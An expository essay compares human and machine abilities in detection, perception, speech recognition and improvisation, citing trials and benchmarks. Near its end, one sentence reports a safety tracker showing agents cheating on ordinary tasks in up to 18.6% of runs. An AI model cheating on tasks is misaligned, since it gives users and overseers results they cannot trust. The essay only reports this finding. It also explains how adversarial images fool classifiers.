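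In a forced choice between two intervals, an observer with a d′ of 2.0 would be right about 92% of the time. The 51.6% in the single-photon experiment corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.06. Older methods, which treat the threshold as a fixed barrier, can make an observer who is more willing to say "yes" appear more sensitive. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* demonstrates this in mice. The older method gave lower thresholds for animals with more false alarms, while signal detection estimates did not depend on the false-alarm rate.

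Faint signals become easier to detect if they repeat. Averaging N independent looks divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of N and leaves the distance between the average readings with and without the signal unchanged, so d′ is multiplied by the square root of N. Sixteen looks with a d′ of 0.5 each give a d′ of 2.0, and getting from 0.06 to 2.0 would take roughly 1,200 looks. A computer can add up 1,200 recordings without losing any, which a person cannot do from memory. Averaging reduces only noise that differs from one look to the next, so an error that the instrument repeats every time remains.

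### Known signals and learned ones

If the shape of a signal is known, a machine can do better than simple averaging. Let the expected signal at successive moments be s₁, s₂, …, s_N, and let the recording at those moments be x₁, x₂, …, x_N. A matched filter multiplies each x by the corresponding s and adds the results. This gives more weight to moments when the signal should be strong and none to moments when it should be absent.

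When a signal is present, the average total rises by the sum of the squares of the s values. If the noise is independent from moment to moment, with standard deviation σ, the total has a standard deviation of σ times the square root of that same sum. Dividing one by the other gives

d′ = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²) / σ

If every s is the same, this reduces to the square-root-of-N rule. For noise that also follows a bell curve, mathematicians have proved that no other method, including any person or trained network, can get a higher hit rate from the same recording at the same false-alarm rate. Engineers worked out the matched filter for radar during the Second World War, so it too is older than the list. Physicists now use it to search for gravitational waves, using computers to compare recordings with large collections of calculated waveforms.

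The proof requires the designer to know both the signal and the noise. Tumours have no standard shape, and the ground under a seismometer shakes for many reasons, including traffic and wind. In such cases, it is useful to train a system on many examples labelled "signal" or "no signal". The system learns to estimate how much more probable a recording is under one label than under the other. An ideal detector would calculate this ratio, and the designer does not need a formula for either case. Where the formula is known, training can at best match the filter.

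In earthquake detection, for example, networks work alone. Seismologists train a network on recordings in which analysts have marked the arrival of each wave, then run it on continuous data from many stations. The resulting catalogues typically contain many more small earthquakes than those compiled by analysts. Some of the extra detections could be false alarms, so seismologists check whether several stations registered waves at times that fit a single source. The catalogues are longer partly because no analyst has time to examine every hour of every recording with equal care.

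### Breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is a much stricter test of a learned system, although the system did not work alone. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two methods of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them.

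The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 and 93 cases, respectively, and says that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

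The trial had a non-inferiority design, intended to show that the new method was no more than 20% worse than the old one. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the method narrowly passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The evidence on detection itself is better. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so the gain was not just a result of calling more healthy women back. The corresponding d′ was about 3.0 with AI support and 2.8 without. The gain came mainly from invasive cancers, which can spread. Gommers and colleagues found no such effect for cancers still confined to where they began.

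The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group of women had their images read by AI alone, so the result cannot show that AI reads them better than a radiologist. It does show that AI can take over part of the search without lowering its overall quality. Mammography also goes beyond item 1 as the committee explained it, because radiologists have to recognise what a visible mark is as well as notice it.

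### Long watches and changed conditions

People get much worse at detection when they have to keep it up for a long time. Fitts and colleagues doubted human monitors partly because of work by Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why radar operators missed echoes. Mackworth's observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a plain dial in regular steps and reported when it occasionally took a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Fitts and colleagues also noted that railways had long relied mainly on automatic equipment to watch for possible collisions.

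The 1951 report left open whether people are poor monitors. It conceded that people monitored electrical substations and might in special cases be more dependable than machines, and it proposed studies of power plants and military lookout posts. But it never connected people's weakness at monitoring with item 1, their ability to detect faint light and sound. The human advantage in detection applies to rested people under ideal conditions. Tinsley's subjects started each trial when they felt ready and learned after each answer whether it was right, and a lookout has neither benefit.

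A machine does not get bored, but it can fail when the noise changes. The observer with a d′ of 2.0 starts with a cut-off halfway between the two averages. The table shows the effect of greater caution, which moves the cut-off up by half a standard deviation, and the effect of doubling the noise while the cut-off stays where it was.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
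| More cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| Noise doubled | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |

A tired lookout who reports fewer ships may have become less sensitive, or may see them as well as before but be less willing to report them. Either change can lower the hit rate by the same amount, but the false-alarm rate helps to tell them apart. A lookout who has only become more cautious could recover the lost hits by lowering the cut-off for reporting again, but would also raise more false alarms. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

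A fixed detector might face doubled noise after a change of equipment or location. Many radar sets continually measure the background and adjust the cut-off to keep false alarms steady, but this does not restore the lost d′. A trained network may also have learned to rely on features of one manufacturer's scanner that another's images lack. Even simple detectors can be limited to a narrow range of signals. The green-light detector that Li and colleagues built registered 75% of photons at its design wavelength but only about 1% at the infrared wavelength used in telecommunications.

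### Verdicts on sensing and deciding

Machines can now detect fainter light and sound than people can. For light, their advantage is large even at wavelengths that suit the eye, and it holds whether or not people can see a single photon. The eye still has a wide field of view and works without refrigeration, but the committee's claim was about the smallest detectable energy. The conclusion for sound is less certain because it rests on microphone specifications and a calculation, with no direct comparison between listeners and machines.

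Machines are now better than people at deciding whether a signal is present in the cases the committee had in mind, where the signal is a faint flash or tone whose form is known in advance. A matched filter applied to a good sensor's recording uses all the information in it, keeps doing so for as long as it has power, and can average over more repetitions than a person can remember. For signals that vary, such as tumours, the MASAI trial supports using machines alongside radiologists but does not show which is better alone.

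## Perceiving patterns of light and sound

The committee's main example of stimulus generalization was a car. People rarely fail to recognise their own car, although the light, the angle and the amount of dust on it differ nearly every time they see it. They recognise triangles just as easily, although triangles come in infinitely many shapes. Fitts and colleagues noted that engineers had not built an instrument this versatile.

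This item needs more than one verdict because it covers three abilities on which machines have progressed at different rates. The first is recognising a familiar object, such as a clean car in daylight. The second is recognising the same object when it looks different, such as when the car is dusty and seen at dusk. The third is sizing up a complex situation, which the committee also included and which depends on seeing how many things are present and where they are.

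### From pixels to a label

A computer receives a colour photograph of a car, 224 pixels square, as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. If the car moves slightly to the left, most of those numbers change. A program that compared the new photograph with a stored one pixel by pixel would find little in common.

A convolutional network starts with filters, small grids of weights that it slides across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds the products. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 50, 50 and 200, and the filter's weights are −1, 0 and +1. The sum is 150, which marks an edge. If extra light adds 30 to every pixel, the values become 80, 80 and 230, and the sum is still 150. If the light halves instead, the sum falls to 75, and later steps have to compensate.

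The network sets negative results to zero and passes the rest to another layer of filters. This layer combines edges into corners and simple textures, and further layers combine those into larger parts such as wheels. The last layer gives each category a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

With scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car", the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

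The computer sets the weights itself during training. It measures the error on each labelled photograph, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct label. In the example, the error is 0.14 if the animal is a cat and 2.1 if it is a dog. The computer then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with more photographs.

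Some of the network's tolerance to change comes from its design. Because the same filter runs over the whole picture, a wheel produces the same response wherever it appears. Many networks also keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so a shift of a pixel or two makes little difference.

A network can learn to tolerate dust or a new angle only from its training photographs. If the photographs labelled "car" include front and side views, the network can reduce its error only by finding features that identify both. Engineers add variety by cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring the pictures, and larger networks trained on more pictures usually handle a wider range of changes. Training only on upright buses does not push a network to learn features that would identify a bus on its side. Firestone describes a network that labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry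 road "snowplow".

Many current systems divide the picture differently. *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, examines the image encoder of Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder cuts a picture into squares 16 pixels wide and turns each into a list of numbers. Its layers update each list with information from the other squares. The encoder then merges every block of four squares into one token, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents an area 32 pixels wide. A language model receives these tokens together with the words of a question and writes an answer.

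### Naming objects and faces

Most of the early evidence on naming came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its creators ran an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, in which programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Because a photograph often contains several objects, a program could make five guesses, and it made an error only if none of them matched the official label. In 2012 a deep network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best team. By 2014 the best rate was 6.7%.

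The often-quoted human error rate of about 5% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that he practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more, with sample pictures of every category on the screen. He made errors on 5.1% of the 1,500. A second person, who had practised on only 100 photographs, made errors on 12.0% of 258. More than a third of Karpathy's errors were confusions between similar kinds of thing, such as the contest's 120 breeds of dog. In about a quarter, he had not realised that the correct category was on the list.

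*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first to surpass human performance. Karpathy's error rate was 5.1%, but he was tested on only 1,500 photographs. Chance alone gives his figure a 95% range of roughly 4.0% to 6.2%, so the network's result was indistinguishable from that of one practised person. At the end of 2015 a deeper network from the same group reached 3.57%, which is below that range.

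This didn't settle whether networks could name things better than people, partly because the contest tested knowledge of dog breeds as much as sight. The networks were also fitted to a particular set of photographs. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using nearly the same procedure as for the original set, the networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

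Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made a better comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They trained five people for the task and accepted every label that correctly described a photograph. The five did as well on the new photographs as on the old, while every network did worse on the new ones. The best networks of 2020 matched the best of the five overall, but people were ahead on categories of inanimate objects, by about 4 points on the old photographs and 10 on the new.

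Networks have improved since. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found that the best networks gave an acceptable label to over 97% of the old photographs with a single guess. On review, nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" were correct, although about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. This test leaves little room for either people or networks to be ahead on ordinary objects, though few people know the names of the breeds, species and car models.

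The committee's example was telling one particular car from others, and the closest well-studied equivalent is recognising faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) asked 184 people to rate whether each of 20 hard-to-match pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant's score was the chance that they would rate a matching pair higher than a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for professional face examiners. The best of four algorithms scored 0.96. With only 20 pairs, luck could explain the algorithm's lead over the examiners, though not its lead over the students.

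### Distorted pictures and odd angles

Dust and bad light are examples of distribution shift for a network trained mainly on clear photographs. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people and networks pictures from 16 everyday categories with twelve kinds of distortion, including low contrast, blur and several types of noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Networks trained on clean pictures became less accurate than people as most of the distortions grew stronger.

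Training on a distortion fixed the problem only for that distortion. A network trained on pictures scattered with black and white specks did better than people on such pictures, but no better than chance when the specks were random shades of grey. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

In a second study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested which features the networks used by making pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard network about 22%. The texture of a small patch is often enough to classify an ordinary photograph, so the network could learn to classify photographs without relying on outlines.

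The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A network of the same design, trained on these pictures, classified images by shape about 81% of the time and handled most distortions better. Firestone reports that Hermann and colleagues got a similar change just by adding blur and colour distortions to the training pictures. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures and is not a fixed property of such networks.

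The test closest to the committee's changes of angle is *ObjectNet* (2019), by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues. They asked people to photograph things in their own homes, at angles and against backgrounds picked at random, so a chair might be lying on its back on a bed. The collection has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, the networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Part of the drop came from clutter, since Ali Borji later recovered 10 to 15 points by cropping the photographs to the object.

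These gaps have narrowed considerably, mainly because newer networks learn from far more pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best networks, some of which had learned from hundreds of millions of images, matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but they still got different pictures wrong than people did. By 2022 the best networks named over 80% of the ObjectNet objects correctly, and in 2023 a very large Google network classified 87% of the conflicting pictures by shape.

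The human scores in that comparison came from glimpses of a fifth of a second, and people improve when they have longer to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that people with enough time recognised objects in odd positions very well, while nearly all the networks and multimodal models did badly. The exception was Google's Gemini 1.5, which was highly robust. With less viewing time, people dropped to the networks' level. Some of the ability that the committee credited to human perception evidently depends on having time for a second look.

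People may also keep an advantage in piecing together an object from scattered visual clues. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests this with twelve families of pictures. On one set of 60 pictures, with the same questions and scoring, two people averaged 66.67%, while GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5 scored between 18% and 30%. Two people are too few for a reliable human baseline, and people did not lead in every family. In one family the best model scored 88% against a human mean of 71%, and in another people scored 89% against 18%.

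### Images made to deceive

Adversarial images are pictures that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The attacker uses the same calculation as in training, but changes the pixels instead of the weights. The computer works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the wrong label more likely, then moves the value slightly in that direction.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose the network's preference for "dog" over "cat" were a simple weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights wᵢ. If the attacker can change each value by at most ε, the largest possible shift in that preference is

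ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N|)

The earlier photograph has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, can shift the preference by about 5.9. That is more than enough to reverse the cat's two-point lead in the earlier example. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the preference by about 0.015. Over such small changes, real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

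This is a serious objection to saying that machines have acquired the ability the committee described. A person who recognises a dusty car tolerates a much larger change than the one that defeats the network. The usual reply is that people are vulnerable too. Elsayed and colleagues found support for this in brief glimpses, when their doglike images of cats misled people as well as networks. Firestone adds that some attacks change a picture by less than a screen can display, so people who are unaffected by them are not resisting anything.

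In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one picture, such as a vase of flowers, and asked which looked more like a cat. More often than chance would predict, people chose the copy that the researchers had altered to make networks classify it as a cat, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

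People and networks are therefore both somewhat sensitive to these patterns, but the effect is much larger in networks. The people in the experiment had to pick one of two pictures, neither of which looked like a cat, and showed a slight preference. The same alteration may cause a network to classify the flowers as a cat with near certainty.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024) estimated the remaining gap. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly. Their best network, trained to resist attacks, classified about 74% of attacked pictures correctly. From a small test, they estimated that people would get only about 90% right, because some attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show. They calculated that networks would also level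 off near 90%, but that reaching this level would take an impractical amount of computing.

### Counting, tracing and judging depth

A controller looking at a radar screen needs to count the aircraft, see which are closest to each other, and identify each one. Researchers now test such abilities mostly on multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 puzzles of the kind found in books for children under 12, such as following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow or spotting two identical figures. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study it was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. On puzzles about which ends a set of lines connect, Gemini scored 13.2% and adults 89.5%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at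 visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model scored above 20.5% at counting stacked blocks in three dimensions, while people scored 100%.

Those results went out of date within the year. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7% on BabyVision for Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That cuts the gap with adults from 44 points to 8. Kimi K3 could write and run Python code to enlarge or measure parts of a picture. Using code is fair if the aim is to test what a machine can do with a picture, but it makes the score a poor measure of the image encoder alone.

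The broadest comparison, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026), tested six leading general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks and compared the results with previously published human scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best on most of the benchmarks.

| Ability | People | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
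| Understanding documents and charts | 89.3% | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| Spatial relations in two dimensions | 95.8% | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| Spatial relations in three dimensions or across several views | 94.1% | 89.6% | 77.2% |
| Counting | 94.0% | 82.7% | 80.3% |
| Questions about driving scenes | 88.1% | 80.8% | 77.1% |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 95.0% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Visual recognition | 98.9% | 77.0% | 72.7% |

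The last row combines several deliberately difficult benchmarks, including V\*, the test of small details, so its large gap need not contradict the results on ImageNet. The human score of 98.9% is almost exactly the one originally reported for V\* and questioned by Kang and colleagues. It may therefore come from that benchmark alone, while the models' scores cover others too. The human figures in the other rows come from different people under different conditions, so gaps of a few points mean little.

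The pattern across the rows is more reliable. GPT-6 Astra matches people on flat pictures and printed information, including the kind of well-designed display the committee had in mind, but does worse than they do at counting and working out three-dimensional layouts. Specialised systems estimate distances more accurately than any of the six, and GPT-6 Astra's errors in reconstructing a scene from several views are more than twice those of the best specialised system. GPT-6 Astra counted better with tools because it could mark each object before adding them up.

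Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores from November 2026 in *HumanSightBench*. GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% of their 2,876 questions correctly in at least one of three attempts, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. It counted 56, 78 and 121 rings of one colour in a picture that had 106. It read the word "cirto" in a comic-strip bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", and failed to see a panda hidden in zigzag stripes.

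These figures exaggerate the gap because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, and removed those that models found easy. A test made of questions that models get right and people find hard would put people far behind. Scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 10.7% on this benchmark's counting questions but 62.4% on those in another benchmark, PerceptionBench, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). Su and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use, but the benchmark does show that models still fail at some things ordinary people find easy.

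Some counting errors may arise after the image encoder has processed the image. *ResVision* used strips of 6 to 20 small shapes, and the encoder turned each strip into ten tokens. A simple classifier could read the correct number from the tokens every time. The language model was right on at least 93% of the strips with fewer than ten shapes, 27% of those with exactly ten, and none of those with more. It seemed to move along the strip by about one token per count, so it lost track of its position when shapes shared a token.

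In Firestone's terms, the encoder had the competence and the whole system failed in performance. A photograph of a shoe with four white stripes shows the same problem. The model counted three stripes at the original size and four in an enlarged copy, although enlarging the photograph added no information. But choosing a better size for each picture raised the average score on 29 benchmarks by less than 3 points, so most of the errors must have other causes.

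How a network learns seems to matter more than its size for perceiving three-dimensional shape. In *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024), Bonnen, Fu and colleagues showed people sets of pictures taken from different angles and asked which picture contained a different object. Some of the objects were abstract shapes that nobody had seen before, so people could not rely on familiar names to tell them apart. The more than 500 participants outperformed every network by a wide margin.

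Two years later, *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reported networks that matched human accuracy on an established test of three-dimensional perception without being trained on it. The networks had learned from sets of pictures taken at different places in the same scene, by predicting where the camera had been and how far away the surfaces were. People get similar clues by moving around. However, these networks are specialised, and matching people on one laboratory test of shape is a narrower achievement than handling the varied scenes in the benchmarks above.

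### Recognising speech

The committee's discussion of perception has no example from hearing, but the 1951 report discusses sound in its chapter on communication. Fitts and colleagues describe a Harvard experiment in which people listened to single-syllable words through noise. When the speaker used only four words, listeners understood all of them. When the vocabulary was 1,000 words and the noise level was the same, the speaker had to repeat each word about five times. The report also notes that messages to a control tower sound almost entirely unintelligible to a newcomer, while an experienced operator follows them easily because 75% to 90% of each message is predictable.

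Speech recognisers also combine sound with predictions about which words are likely. They cut a recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, and measure the energy at different frequencies in each. These measurements form a picture, with time along one side and frequency along the other, which a deep network processes much as it would a photograph. In many recent systems, a second network then writes the transcript piece by piece, using the sound and the words it has already written.

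Researchers score the transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a controller says "turn left heading two one zero descend to four thousand" and the recogniser outputs "turn left heading two nine zero descend four thousand feet". It has substituted "nine" for "one", deleted "to" and inserted "feet". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. The three errors count equally, although only the wrong heading would endanger anyone.

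Microsoft researchers Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system had reached human parity in transcribing recorded telephone calls. When strangers discussed a set topic, professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% and the system 5.8%. For calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% and 11.0%.

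The claim depended on how carefully the transcribers had worked. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) hired several transcribers and had another person check the results. The best transcriber had error rates of 5.1% on calls between strangers and 6.8% on the more casual calls. IBM's system, at 5.5% and 10.3%, was better than Microsoft's but worse than the best transcriber, especially on the casual calls. Microsoft reached 5.1% on the calls between strangers later that year.

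As with images, the next large improvement came from more varied training data. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings from the web. Whisper did as well as an older system on LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, but made about 55% fewer errors than that system on other recordings. On 25 recordings also sent to professional transcription services, Whisper's error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of the human transcribers' rate.

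In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared how well British listeners and several speech recognition systems recognised the same sentences in noise. Some of the speakers wore face masks, and the background was either steady noise or the sound of a pub. People did better than all the smaller or older systems. The largest version of Whisper did better than people in every condition except the pub noise, which contains other voices.

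For unfamiliar accents, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues compared speech recognisers with human listeners on noisy recordings of English spoken as a second language. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (2024), they found that Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but three other recognisers were not. Whisper's errors differed from the listeners' errors, particularly in heavy noise. A good result for one accent may not carry over to others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average error rate of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. They did not measure how well people understood the same recordings.

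Machines and people are harder to compare on overlapping speech. *Super-human multi-talker speech recognition* (Hershey, Rennie and colleagues, 2010) describes the first time a machine beat people at it, in a very restricted test. Two people spoke short commands at once into one microphone, using a tiny vocabulary, and the task was to pick out what one of them had said. The system's error rate was 21.6%, compared with 22.3% for human listeners.

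Natural conversation is much harder for recognisers. The CHiME contests use recordings of real dinner parties, made with distant microphones as guests interrupt each other, and recognisers make many more errors on them than on a single clear voice. The contests do not measure how much better people are at this task, because the transcribers who prepared the correct answers listened to recordings from microphones that each guest wore. A person with only the distant recording would also miss words.

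Speech recognisers also sometimes invent text, which human transcribers seldom do. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken, more often when the speaker paused for a long time. The network that writes the words had predicted a likely continuation without support from the audio. These phrases count as ordinary insertions in the word error rate, but a reader cannot detect them without the recording.

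### Verdicts on naming, altered conditions and spatial structure

Machines have overtaken people at naming familiar categories. A network can name far more kinds of object than an ordinary person can, and the best face-matching algorithm of 2018 was already much more accurate than untrained people. On the most common objects, people and machines both make so few errors that neither is clearly ahead. Machines also transcribe a single clear voice about as accurately as professionals.

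People still generalise to altered conditions better than machines do, but in far fewer cases than the committee claimed. The best networks now match people at recognising blurred, noisy or low-contrast images that people see only briefly, and one speech recogniser beat listeners in steady noise. People remain clearly better at recognising pictures that someone has altered to deceive a network. They may also be better at seeing hidden figures, though only two people took the matched test. There is no fair recent comparison for conversations in which several people speak at once.

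People are also still better than machines at seeing spatial structure, though their lead shrank quickly during 2026. GPT-6 Astra now matches them on flat layouts, and specialised networks match them on one test of solid shape. People are still more accurate at counting, finding things in three-dimensional scenes and understanding the view from a car.

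## Improvising and using flexible procedures

Fitts and colleagues based item 3 on the premise that a machine's flexibility "is fixed by the amount that was built into it". Their example of human flexibility was the paragraph they were writing, which they could have worded in many ways without changing the point.

The committee gave a related example a page earlier, under the heading of overloading. Automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed opinion held that human operators would have put at least some calls through. Fitts and colleagues doubted that this was a general rule but did not want planners to dismiss it.

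Improvising can mean producing variety, as in rewording a paragraph, or finding a procedure that works after the usual one has failed, as in getting calls through an overloaded exchange. When the work takes place on a computer, learned systems now do better at finding a working procedure than at producing variety.

### How a learned system can exceed its designer's plans

A language model writes by choosing one word, or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next word a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Users can make the choice more or less adventurous with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the conversion:

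probability of word i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 would change those in the earlier cat, dog and car example from 87%, 12% and 2% to about 67%, 24% and 9%, so unlikely words come up more often. Each chosen word affects the scores of all later words, so a different early choice can lead to a different paragraph, or to a different way of solving a problem, without a designer having listed the solutions.

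Sampling many solutions helps if something can pick out a good one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time would solve it at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. When the task is to write a computer program, a set of tests can identify the successful attempt. The chance of success is lower when the attempts are alike, because they then tend to fail together.

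A search can reduce the wasted effort. The software extends several partial solutions by one step, scores them, drops the weakest and continues from the rest. This requires a way to score unfinished solutions, which is easier to find for chess than for essay writing. A model that can write and run code can also make a new tool for the task, such as a program that reads an unfamiliar file format.

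The committee concluded that a machine would attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for, which is false of learned systems. Someone could still defend the committee's broader premise by saying that developers built in these systems' flexibility when they chose the network and its training data, but in that sense inheritance and schooling also fix a person's flexibility.

### An agent that goes wrong and recovers

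An agent can revise as well as sample, because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose someone gives an agent a file of scheduled and actual landing times for 400 flights and asks for the average delay.

1. The agent opens the file and reads the first few rows. One flight was due at 22:10 and landed at 22:25.
2. It writes a short program that subtracts the scheduled time from the actual time and averages the results. The program crashes at row 212, where the actual time is "DIV".
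3. The agent searches for other rows like this and finds six. It infers that these flights diverted to another airport, and changes the program to leave them out.
4. The program now runs and gives an average of −32 minutes, which would mean that flights typically landed half an hour early. The agent lists the most extreme results. A flight due at 23:50 landed at 00:20, and the program counted it as 1,410 minutes early instead of 30 minutes late.
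5. The agent adds 1,440 minutes, a full day, to any result below −720. This corrects 12 flights, and the average becomes 12 minutes late. The agent reports this figure and mentions the six flights it left out.

Nobody had to plan for diverted flights or midnight. The crash was easier to find than the midnight mistake because it produced an error message. The midnight mistake produced an ordinary-looking number, which a weaker agent might have reported. An agent can revise its approach only if something in the result indicates that the approach has failed.

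The freedom to try other methods also leads agents to use some that their users do not want. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows agents cheating on ordinary tasks at rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### Many ways to write one paragraph

Divergent thinking is psychologists' term for the ability to produce many different ideas. In one quick test, people name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance in meaning between the words, which it estimates from how people use them in large collections of text. For example, "cat" is much closer to "dog" than to "thimble".

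*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on this test. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. However, the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead.

GPT-4 also repeated itself, using the word "microscope" in about 70% of its lists. A single list containing "microscope" can score well, but someone who asks for a hundred lists will get less variety than they would expect from the scores.

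Models from different companies also give similar answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave 22 models and about 100 people several creativity tests. The models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

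Two likely causes are that companies train their models on much of the same text, and that later stages of training reward the kinds of answers most raters like. Raising the temperature brings back some variety, but raising it too far produces nonsense.

Similar answers matter more for a group than for one user. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser studied about 300 writers and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more alike than those written without help.

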